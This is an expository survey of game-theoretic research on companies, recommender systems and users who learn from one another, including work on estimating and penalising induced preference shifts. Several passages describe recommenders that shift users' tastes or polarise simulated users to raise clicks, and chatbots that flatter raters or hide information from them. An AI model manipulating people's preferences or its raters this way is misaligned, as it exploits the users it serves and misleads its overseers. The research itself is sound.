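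Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved in October that finding a leader's best plan against such learners is computationally hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible. Earlier work had shown this for learners who use exponential weights and leaders who choose one definite action per round. The new proof covers a broad class of mean-based learners and holds even if the leader may use mixed strategies.

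The proof takes a problem known to be hard, finding a large set of points in a network with no two connected, and turns it into a game. The leader has to prepare each point before it can benefit from it, and preparing two connected points triggers a response from the learner that limits the benefit. Planning is easy when one side's gain is the other's loss, because the leader can best-respond to the learner's current probabilities on every round.

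The result gives users little protection, because it concerns finding the best plan in worst-case games, where the number of actions grows with the length of play. A company can give a product away and charge for it later without any difficult computation.

A more practical obstacle is that the leader may not know what users want. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs, which the leader does not know. Whatever the leader does, some no-regret learner will keep the leader's payoff well below the Stackelberg value in one of the two games. If the leader knows something about how the learner updates, it can often infer the payoffs and then steer the learner. The paper proves this for two kinds of learner, including one with two actions that always moves towards a higher payoff.

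Experiments on mean-based learners take many rounds because such learners respond to their whole history, not just to the leader's latest change. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) avoids many of these rounds by having the leader try only small changes to its current strategy. No small change would improve the resulting strategy, though a very different one might be better. A company does something similar when it tests minor variations of its product.

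### Optimistic followers, and leaders who must also learn

Some learners favour actions they have rarely tried. A standard rule of this kind, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), scores each action by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the learner has tried it. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) shows how a leader can exploit a follower who uses such a rule. The leader makes one action very rewarding for the follower for a while, then switches to a strategy under which that action is good for the leader and bad for the follower. The follower keeps choosing the action until its score falls below another's. The leader beats the Stackelberg value if the extra payoff it gets during this period exceeds what it gave up to make the action rewarding.

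The simulations give little support for a large advantage. In the main example, the follower kept choosing the bad action for about 3,500 rounds after the switch. Kocabay and colleagues report that the deceptive leader earned 150,188 over 200,000 rounds, compared with 95,009 for their baseline. But the Stackelberg value of that game is 10/11 per round, or about 181,800 over all rounds, so the deceptive leader earned less than an ordinary commitment could have secured. In randomly generated games, it earned about a fifth as much as the baseline. A follower who restarted its learning after a sudden drop in payoff stopped choosing the bad action within three rounds.

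The company often has to learn too. In *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024) model two sides who each see only their own noisy payoffs, such as a recommender system and a user who is still finding out what she likes. They prove that no pair of learning rules can guarantee both sides their Stackelberg payoffs. Small errors by one side can greatly reduce the other's payoff when their interests differ.

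Donahue and colleagues therefore use a more lenient target, which allows for small errors by the other side. The smallest total shortfall that both sides can guarantee then grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, so cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds. If the two sides agree on which outcomes are substantially different, even while ranking them differently, a hundred times as many rounds are enough. The leader should wait for the follower to settle before drawing conclusions, since early responses partly reflect the follower's experiments. How fast each side learns relative to the other can even determine which of them leads.

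### Whether people learn like this

The best field evidence comes from advertisers. Braverman and colleagues cite research on Bing's advertising auctions in which most bidders' behavior was consistent with no-regret learning. Hartline adds that bids in such auctions often move in cycles and look like the output of algorithms, so the evidence may be more about software than about people.

Laboratory data are closer to the question. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) uses an experiment in which people played one of 12 games 200 times for money, in 108 sessions of eight players each. The method assumes that players have low regret and infers their unobserved payoffs from their choices. Hartline reports that a method of this kind predicted the results of several experiments with people better than classical models did.

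This suggests that low regret describes people reasonably well in simple repeated games, but it doesn't show that a leader could exploit them. Each player in those 12 games had only two actions, and with two actions a no-regret learner also has no swap regret. The players also faced other people who were learning, rather than a leader with a plan.

People may be harder to exploit than a mean-based learner. Someone who has enjoyed a free app for a year will probably notice when it starts to charge more than it is worth to her, and can stop using it that day. Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that their buyers look irrational, but reply that a buyer cannot know whether a high price will last. That reply is more convincing when quality declines gradually than when a price jumps. Most users also face far fewer rounds than the theorems require.

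The theory fits software that learns on a user's behalf more closely than it fits human users. Advertisers already leave bidding to commercial programs, and most standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. A shopping agent built on one of them might keep overpaying for longer than its owner would. An agent with low swap regret, including regret about how it would have acted with a lower value, would be much harder to exploit.

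## How the order of play can reverse, so that users lead

In most of the examples so far, a company fixed its rule and users adjusted to it. But some systems retrain within hours, while people may take weeks to change their habits. Such a system adapts to users' existing behaviour before they reconsider it, so their behaviour becomes the fixed strategy and the system follows.

### The slower side leads

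*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this reversal with spam. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers who rewrite their emails every week can settle on whatever gets through, so the filter's owner leads. If the owner instead retrains the filter every couple of hours, an email that gets past the current filter is of little use, because for most of the week it will face a filter trained on that same email. The spammers do better to choose emails that would still get through after retraining, which makes them the leaders.

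Zrnic and colleagues call a company proactive if it updates more slowly than its users and reactive if it updates faster. They prove that, with a large enough gap in speed, play approaches the outcome in which the slower side leads, so users lead when the company is reactive. The proof treats users as no-regret learners. When the company is reactive, users learn how well each way of behaving serves them after the company has responded to it. The company needs no foresight in this case, since it only has to keep fitting its model to the latest data.

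Leading takes more work because the company has to keep each version in place until users have settled, then try a slightly different one. With the simple method that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, the upper bound on the company's total shortfall grows in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of versions. To cut the bound on the average shortfall per version to a tenth, the company would need ten thousand times as many versions.

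### Why both sides may prefer that users lead

In *strategic classification*, people change what a model observes about them to get a better decision. For example, loan applicants may open many credit cards to raise their credit scores. Researchers usually assume that the lender leads by publishing or deploying a model, but Zrnic and colleagues found cases where both the lender and the applicants are better off if the applicants lead.

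One of these cases is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a lender predicts how well a loan will go from one number that applicants report, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 when everyone is honest. Each honest unit predicts one unit of the outcome. Applicants can all inflate the number by the same amount m, up to 2 units, and the lender multiplies the reported number by a weight w. Applicants gain wm on average. The lender's loss, apart from unavoidable noise, is

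½[(1 − w)² + w²m²].

For a given m, this is smallest when w = 1/(1 + m²), so the lender relies less on the number when applicants inflate it more.

| Order of play | Inflation m | Weight w | Lender's loss | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lender leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the lender's weight on the number is fixed, applicants always gain by inflating the number as much as they can. If the lender retrains after every change, more inflation also lowers the weight. The applicants' gain from inflating by m is then m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1. Applicants therefore limit their inflation to keep the number informative, which also benefits the lender.

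The example is somewhat artificial, because a real lender could cancel a uniform inflation by subtracting a constant from every score. This correction does not fully solve the problem in the second case, logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Here only the applicants with bad outcomes alter their data, so they become harder to tell apart from those with good outcomes. Against any fixed model, they alter their data as much as they can, which is also what hurts the lender most. If they lead, they may choose to alter it less. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in this setting neither side does worse when the applicants lead than when the lender leads.

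In the simulations, both sides did strictly better when applicants led, provided that 10 or 50 percent of applicants had good outcomes and the others could alter their data a lot. The order of play made no difference in the long run when 90 percent had good outcomes, or when applicants could make only smaller changes.

This is consistent with the theorem that commitment never hurts a leader in a two-player game. That theorem compares leading with simultaneous play, and in the table the lender loses 0.40 in both cases. It does not compare leading with following, and here the lender does better by following.

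In other games, the two sides disagree about who should lead. In the feed game, the company's best reply is clips whatever viewers do, so if viewers lead, they keep their visits brief and each side gets 1. If the company leads with half clips and half long videos, it gets 2.5 and viewers get 0.5. Each side therefore wants to lead by adapting more slowly than the other. Zrnic and colleagues point out that such a contest could prevent any interaction, with each side waiting for the other to adapt.

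### Users who act together

Users have to coordinate to lead a system that learns from everyone. The applicants in these models move as one group, but real applicants decide separately. One person among thousands barely affects the lender's next model, so each applicant does best to inflate by the full 2 units, whatever the others do. If they all do this, the weight falls to 0.2 and their gain falls back to 0.40.

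Ride-hailing drivers have reversed the order of play. Zrnic and colleagues cite research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who found that drivers sometimes agreed to log off together. The pricing algorithm registered a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers then logged back on. The tactic works because the algorithm updates prices quickly. A company that changed fares once a month would hardly notice an hour's shortage. The drivers also have to trust one another, because anyone who secretly stays online gets the higher fares without losing any work.

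Music listeners could coordinate by changing their playlists. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that one altered playlist has little effect on a recommender, but that many people with a shared aim can steer it while leaving other users' recommendations largely the same.

In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) study users who act on behalf of others. On TikTok, for instance, readers have encouraged one another to engage with books by marginalised authors, whom they believed the algorithm was suppressing. In the paper's model, a recommender has only some of the ratings that users could give, so it keeps the strongest patterns and drops the weak ones. The tastes of a small group form a weak pattern, so the recommender shows its members popular items they do not much like.

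If enough mainstream users deliberately engage with a niche item, the pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep. If they engage too much, the recommender misclassifies them as members of the small group and starts recommending niche items to them too. Fedorova and colleagues identify conditions under which some amount of boosting between these limits improves the small group's recommendations without making anyone else's worse.

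They tested the idea with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and review books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on data in which 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked popular books had each added one of ten niche books, along with one, three or seven earlier books by niche authors. The targeted niche readers could get much better recommendations, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But few real campaigns could recruit 80 percent of mainstream readers, so the test provides little evidence of what a small movement could achieve.

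A campaign of this kind may also benefit the company it targets. In the model, a company that maximises engagement gains because participants interact with more content than they otherwise would. The users lead in the sense that the recommender responds to them, but they influence it through activity that the company sells to advertisers.

Different groups may also try to steer a system toward different outcomes. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out that real collective action is often split among groups that differ in size, strategy and immediate goals. They derive limits on how much such groups can influence a classifier, which each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' plans.

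### How one user can lead a feed

A single viewer has more influence over a personalised feed, because part of what the system learns concerns only her. The company may keep its learning rule, such as how much a "like" counts, for a year but update its estimate of her tastes after every video. The company leads when it sets the rule, but under that rule the viewer leads by choosing what the system learns about her. This is why Cen and colleagues' 2023 paper could model the platform as moving first, while *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models the user as the leader.

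In the second paper, Ali Shirali divides the user into two selves. A deliberate self decides whether to accept an item, and an impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. The feed maximises the time the user spends, but she may spend the most time on things she values least. Someone who wants calm music while working may still end up spending an hour on a favourite singer. An engineer who wants a quick answer from a chatbot may get drawn into a long conversation.

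Suppose tempting items hold the user for 10 minutes on average and valued ones for 5, and she always accepts the valued ones. If she accepts tempting items with probability f, the feed gets an average of 10f minutes each time it offers one. Once the feed has learned her habits, it will offer valued items only if 10f is less than 5, so she has to accept tempting items less than half the time. In general, f must be below the average time she spends on a valued item divided by the average time she spends on a tempting one.

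This is enough if the feed has already identified what kind of user she is. Suppose instead that it hasn't, and that 30 percent of users are like her while the other 70 percent accept everything. Even if all the users like her refused every tempting item, a tempting item would get an average of 7 minutes from an unknown user, compared with 5 for a valued item. A feed that considers only the next item will therefore start with a tempting one. She has to refuse it to show that she is different, and she loses whatever enjoyment it would have given her.

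### The critical horizon

Refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Suppose a valued item is worth 1 to her and a tempting one 0.8. If she accepts everything, she gets 0.8 from each item. If she refuses the first item, she gets nothing from it and 1 from each item after that, because only users like her refuse. Over N items, refusing the first gives her N − 1 and accepting everything gives her 0.8N, so refusing is better only if N is more than 5.

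Shirali derives the same threshold for a user who gradually discounts the future. If r(b) is the value of a valued item and r(a) that of a tempting one, the *critical horizon* is

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

A user who looks less far ahead accepts every item, so the feed doesn't change and keeps showing her the items that hold her longest. Although she moved first, she behaves exactly as a company that sells her attention would have chosen. She loses 0.2 on every item for as long as she uses the feed, whereas a more patient user gives up only the first item.

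The horizon is longest when the two kinds of item are almost equally good. If tempting items are worth 0.95, the user has to look more than 20 items ahead, although she loses only 0.05 per item by giving in. The horizon is also longer when the feed responds slowly. If the feed changed only after ten refusals, a user who values tempting items at 0.8 would have to look more than 50 items ahead.

Giving her a dislike button can shorten the critical horizon, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.05. The click identifies her type, so she no longer has to refuse every tempting item to reveal it. But she still has to accept fewer than half of them, or the feed would keep offering them. Her average payoff from the first item is now almost 0.4, minus 0.05 for the click, instead of 0. Pressing the button is better than accepting everything if 0.35 + (N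 − 1) exceeds 0.8N, which lowers the critical horizon from 5 items to 3.25.

The button helps her only if the effort of clicking is less than the value she gets from the tempting items she still accepts, which is 0.4 here. It doesn't change the company's goal. The feed responds to the click only because it predicts that this user will refuse many tempting items. If she clicked and then watched them all anyway, the company would have no reason to change the feed.

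Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. The assumption that the deliberate self controls whether to accept an item is more doubtful. In a feed that plays the next video automatically, the impulsive self may make that decision too, in which case the user cannot commit to refusing anything.

Refusing can also protect a user's opinions. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that recommendations influence their views and watch less as a result. These users can prevent or limit an unwanted shift in their opinions and still get some benefit from the platform.

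### Whether people try to steer their feeds

The best behavioural evidence is still the 2024 music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, in which people's use of likes and dislikes depended on what they had read about the algorithm. The researchers analysed data from 657 of the 750 people recruited. Compared with a group that read nothing about how the algorithm learns, people who read that it relied on likes and dislikes rated about three more songs in the five-minute session, and people who read that it relied on listening time rated about three fewer. The second result is more informative because the description of listening time did not mention likes or dislikes. These participants seem to have concluded for themselves that ratings no longer mattered much.

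Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, and skipped more songs within the first five seconds. The effect on ratings was larger among people who used music services more than once a week, who presumably had more to gain from good recommendations. People over 35 adapted as well as younger ones.

Cen and colleagues were surprised to find that the description of the algorithm did not have a significantly larger effect on participants who expected recommendations than on those who did not. This fits less well with the idea that people were steering the algorithm to get better recommendations, since the first group had more reason to do so. The researchers suggest that people already believed, from using other services, that ratings count most, and acted on that belief whatever they had read. Another possibility is that some participants were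 following what looked like a hint about how to use the player.

The experiment also shows only that people tried to influence the algorithm. The songs were random, so nothing participants did during the sessions could improve what they heard. The survey finding that nearly half of participants do this in daily life is not very precise. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the results averaged 47 percent with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

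A later survey suggests the same. In May 2025, Fedorova and colleagues asked 100 Americans about their use of recommendation platforms. Sixty-eight had deliberately interacted with something to get more of it, and 62 had deliberately avoided something to get less. Thirty-two had tried to influence what other people saw, usually to promote a creator they supported or to stop harmful posts from spreading. The survey asked whether people had ever done these things, so the figures don't measure how often they do them.

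*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared posts to shape their own and other people's feeds. They acted on "folk theories", which are informal and possibly mistaken beliefs about how the algorithm works.

Craig Boutilier, Martin Mladenov and Guy Tennenholtz expect much less strategic behaviour in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, but part of the disagreement is about definitions. They describe a listener who wants more songs by an artist, so she plays one of the artist's songs that she does not especially like. If she thinks the recommender follows a fixed rule or is trying to help her, they call this planning. They would call it strategic only if she thought the recommender was pushing content for its own purposes and she was trying to counter that. Cen and colleagues count both as strategic, and both fit the definition used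 here, because in each case she acts partly to influence later recommendations.

Users can steer a feed by rule of thumb even if they rarely think about how the whole system will settle, as Boutilier and his co-authors expect. To lead the feed, they must also persist beyond the critical horizon, and these studies did not measure whether people do that.

In Cen and colleagues' 2023 model, users' attempts to steer the algorithm, even clumsy ones, can help the company at first, because users whose interests are close to the company's give it useful cues. But steering causes problems when the company considers a different algorithm, because data collected under the old one are a poor guide to how users would behave under the new one. A listener who skips a song to avoid a week of similar ones might play it to the end under another algorithm.

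Cen and colleagues also doubt that companies can solve this by waiting longer before they use new data. They assume that users care about which recommendations they eventually get, but not how long it takes to get them. Users in Shirali's model do care about timing, so a long enough delay would make some of them give up. The more accurate assumption probably varies by user.

### A campaign that retrained the feed

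Users can also change a system without trying to. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyse an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The company asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It ranked these videos higher for a random tenth of its users between 1 and 5 a.m., until each user had received one.

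Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, time spent on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75 percent and total time by 2.18 percent. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1 percent higher for six weeks afterwards, and night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

Only 18 percent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the second. If the whole effect came from the people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, their night use rose by 93 percent. A single video of under 30 seconds is unlikely to have caused that increase by itself.

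Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked. Because these people rarely saw any, the recommender had little data to correct the mistake with. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender changed their feeds. The share of recommendations that went to games, for example, was about 4 percent larger than in the comparison group, both during the campaign and for eight weeks afterward. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content tended to gain the most.

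The company moved first by launching the campaign, viewers responded, and the recommender then adapted to them. Nothing suggests that the viewers meant to train it. The company wanted them to sleep, but the recommender it had built ranked videos by expected engagement, and the reminders gave it better information about what would keep them awake.

The company's choice of which videos to offer also limits how far users can lead. A viewer cannot show interest in a kind of video that her feed never offers.

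Another explanation is that the reminders worked as advertisements and made people want more celebrity content. The changes in the feeds are good evidence that the recommender adapted, but it would also have adapted if people's tastes had changed. Viewers became more likely to watch what the recommender offered in almost every category, which could mean that it matched their tastes better or that they wanted to watch more videos in general.

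## How a leader can gain by changing what users want

In the feed game, the company's Stackelberg value is 2.5 because a long evening of short clips is worth nothing to viewers, so the company has to mix in long videos to keep them. Suppose that after some months of the half-and-half rule, viewers have grown fond of clips, and a long evening of them is now worth 1.2 instead of 0. The company can then drop the long videos, and viewers will stay because a brief visit is still worth only 1. The company earns 3 and viewers get 1.2.

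No commitment could have earned the company 3 under the old payoffs. A standard Stackelberg game cannot represent this gain, because it treats the follower's payoffs as fixed. It also gives us no way to judge whether viewers are better off. They get 1.2 by their new tastes but 0 by their old ones, compared with the 1 they got from simultaneous play.

### A recommender that plans four videos ahead

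*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. In the ordinary version, a system in state s takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ with some probability and brings a reward. The extended version adds θ, which describes the person's current preferences and any beliefs or moods that affect how she judges things. The action now leads to a new pair (s′, θ′) with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The reward is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times.

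Suppose a viewer watches every gardening video for 6 minutes. She watches her first true-crime video for only 2 minutes, but each one she watches adds 3 minutes to the next, up to a limit of 11. Suppose minutes watched measure how much she enjoys a video. The table shows her total viewing time.

| Videos shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only gardening | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
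| Only true crime | 2 | 7 | 15 | 26 | 37 |

A recommender that maximises viewing time over one, two or three videos shows gardening. If it plans four or more videos ahead, it starts with true crime, which the user likes less, because once she acquires a taste for it she will watch for longer. Compared with showing gardening, this loses 5 minutes of viewing on the first two videos and gains 7 on the next two.

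Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and one action permanently switches them from one to the other. If the person's average reward after the switch can exceed the best average available without it, a system that adds up rewards as the person experiences them will cause the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead. Here the average is 11 after the switch and 6 without it.

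A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but erodes users' trust later, so only a recommender with a short horizon gains from it. According to the 2024 paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Incentives that nobody planned

A recommender can learn to exploit users' changing tastes even if no engineer has modeled how they change. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns which ones lead to higher total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained such a system to recommend 30 political posts in a row to simulated users, with clicks as the reward. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent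 of the others. Posts from the opposing side raised users' chance of later clicking on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 percent.

The system observed only its own recommendations and the clicks. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not raise centrist users' clicks this way, so it recommended posts that matched their initial tastes.

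Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. The true-crime feed meets this definition, because if the user's tastes were fixed at 6 and 2 minutes, the recommender would always show gardening.

The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows only that a standard algorithm can find such an opportunity where one exists. They also tested a simple alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the best record, and it earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to tampering even though other policies were about as good. The similar rewards also suggest that a company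 in this simulated market could give up tampering without losing much reward.

Companies still train recommenders on long-term goals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses signals that appear sooner than retention data, and reports significant gains in engagement and retention in a long-running A/B test. These gains could come from better matching, changes in users' tastes, or both.

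Repeated selection can have the same effect even when each recommender optimizes only for the next step. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Their simplest test is a game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should never cooperate, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost never did.

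The researchers then trained many of these learners side by side. At regular intervals, they replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although each still learned only from its current reward. Learners that happened to have cooperated in the previous round scored higher, so the selection step copied them.

Long A/B tests can favor feeds that change users' tastes, just as they favor feeds that change users' habits. Suppose a company compares a true-crime feed with a gardening feed by viewing time in the last week of a three-month test. By then, users watch 11 minutes per true-crime video and 6 minutes per gardening video, so the company keeps the true-crime feed.

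Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When equally accurate recommenders were compared, selection caused extra change only above about 60 percent accuracy.

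The proposed remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. For an A/B test, this would mean moving users between versions so often that no version benefits from the tastes it created. Rotation largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Estimating a shift before deployment

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that companies predict how a new recommender would change its users before they release it. The method has five steps:

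1. Collect records of the items that past recommenders offered and the ones users chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from this history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes that choices follow a quantal response formula and trains the network to predict the next choice.
3. Simulate the new recommender. It offers some items, the model draws a choice, and the simulation adds both to the history and repeats.
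4. Simulate a recommender that picks items at random. The resulting preferences stand in for how tastes would have changed "naturally", without a recommender.
5. Value the items that users choose under the new recommender in three ways: by their tastes at the time, by their initial tastes and by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. Train the recommender to maximise the sum, which penalises it for items that only the shifted tastes would value.

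In the true-crime example, random recommendations would give an average taste for crime of 2 minutes before the first video, 3.5 before the second, 5 before the third and 6.5 before the fourth. Four crime videos are therefore worth 17 by the random-feed tastes. They are worth 26 by her tastes when she watches each one and 8 by her initial tastes, which brings the total to 51. Four gardening videos are worth 24 by each of the three measures, or 72 in total, so the penalised recommender shows gardening.

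The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The table gives average totals for recommenders that the researchers trained and scored with full knowledge of how these users changed.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Random-feed tastes | Sum |
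|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but it did so by recommending items that users would initially have considered worthless. The penalty corrected this and reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a company that depends on advertising revenue would probably disagree.

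A real company would have to train on the estimated model of users from step 2. When the researchers did this, the penalty reduced engagement by only 14 percent and raised the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. The estimated model predicted a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender, above the true 3.36, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly. This is encouraging because a company mainly needs to know which of its candidates is worse. But the test favoured the method because the network learned from users who followed the assumed choice formula. When the researchers gave the network a somewhat wrong formula, its estimates of preferences stayed fairly accurate.

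With real users, it is also hard to tell whether a recommender has changed their tastes or discovered tastes they already had. Luo and colleagues favour discovery as the explanation for the lasting changes in people's feeds after the celebrity campaign. If a model counted discovered tastes as changed ones, it would penalise a recommender for learning what its users already liked.

### What the comparison should be

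In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) find penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but object to using random recommendations to define a natural shift. The true-crime example supports their objection. Over ten videos, showing only true crime scores 186 on the penalised objective and showing only gardening scores 180. A random feed would also have turned this viewer into a crime fan, so using it as the baseline treats most of the change as natural.

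Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also use a comparison policy, but let it depend on the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor. They would cap the distance between a user's preferences and those she would have had under the comparison policy, both in total and at any one time. They point out that comparing a system with no intervention works badly when people's preferences already reflect harm, as in addiction, because it counts recovery as a deviation. The paper proposes a framework without experiments and leaves open how to measure the distance and where to set the caps.

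### How easily high ratings can mislead

Tastes can also change when a recommender has no foresight and nobody selects for the change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that many recommenders assume fixed preferences, although the people who use them change. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out one version of what can happen. They represent a user's tastes by an arrow p and an item by an arrow q, both of length 1. The user's rating of the item is p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After the user sees the item, her tastes become

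p + η(p·q)q,

rescaled to length 1, where η measures how easily she is influenced. She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes.

Suppose she rates an item at 0.5 and η is 0.1. If the recommender shows her nothing else, her rating rises to 0.83 after 10 viewings and 0.97 after 20. The same approach works with any item she likes even slightly. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many times she views the item. If people do change in this way, high ratings are weak evidence that a recommender has found what they originally wanted.

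Users who start near the same item also become more alike, which the paper calls *mode collapse*. A large catalogue reduces the problem but does not remove it, because each user still moves towards whichever item the recommender repeats.

Dean and Morgenstern consider a recommender whose goal is to leave a user's tastes where they started. Repeatedly showing her the item closest to her tastes fails, because it pulls them towards that item. Showing her a random mixture of items can work. For example, if her tastes lie halfway between two items, showing each half the time pulls her equally in both directions. The proof that this works requires a sufficiently varied catalogue and a user who becomes harder to influence over time. The recommender also has to be given her initial tastes or infer them from her early ratings, which is difficult because the items shown to collect those ratings also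 change her tastes.

Users in this model watch whatever appears, whereas some people watch less to protect their opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) find in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* that recommendations can eventually stop directly affecting the opinions of people who do this. Under some conditions, these people would rather adjust their consumption than keep it fixed, even though they see less.

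### Whose preferences should count

Keeping preferences fixed is one goal, but people often want to change. People who agree on the facts can still reach opposite verdicts if they choose different goals. The table lists how much four videos in the true-crime example are worth to the same viewer under different tastes.

| Tastes used to value the videos | Four true-crime videos | Four gardening videos |
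|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start | 8 | 24 |
| Her tastes under a random feed | 17 | 24 |
| Her tastes while watching each video | 26 | 24 |
| Her tastes at the end | 44 | 24 |

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight such standards and finds a serious problem with each. Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences prevents a recommender from gaining from a new taste, but it can also entrench the old one. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot serves a man's initial preferences and so keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would later have questioned. The standard can even reward a change for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become one, and he then hates being a poet.

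Judging by final preferences makes more sense if people grow wiser, but it gives a system the strongest incentive to influence them. The 2024 paper compares this standard to a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A model can then score well by flattering its raters or hiding information from them. Adding up satisfaction as it occurs is close to what recommenders do when they maximise total clicks. The far-sighted feed chose true crime under this standard.

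Other standards restrict what the system may consider or cause. If it must leave preferences exactly as they would have been without it, it often can do nothing. If it may consider only the next step, it can still gain from showing clickbait. Another option is to treat one set of preferences as correct, such as those the person would have without bias, but then someone has to decide what those are.

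The numbers alone don't determine whether the influence is desirable. Suppose the videos the viewer comes to like are in Spanish, and she is learning the language. The table would be the same, but most people would approve of a feed that kept showing them. Carroll and colleagues make this point with an example in which a recommender turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100, but the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers.

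Their most cautious standard requires the system to be at least as good for the person as not having it, judged by every set of preferences she could come to have. It also excludes a policy if another that meets this requirement is better by some of those preferences and no worse by the rest. Suppose that without the feed the viewer would do something worth 12 to her, whatever her tastes. Four gardening videos pass at 24, and four true-crime videos fail because they are worth only 8 by her initial tastes. Feeds with one, two or three crime videos also pass, and the standard gives no way to choose among them.

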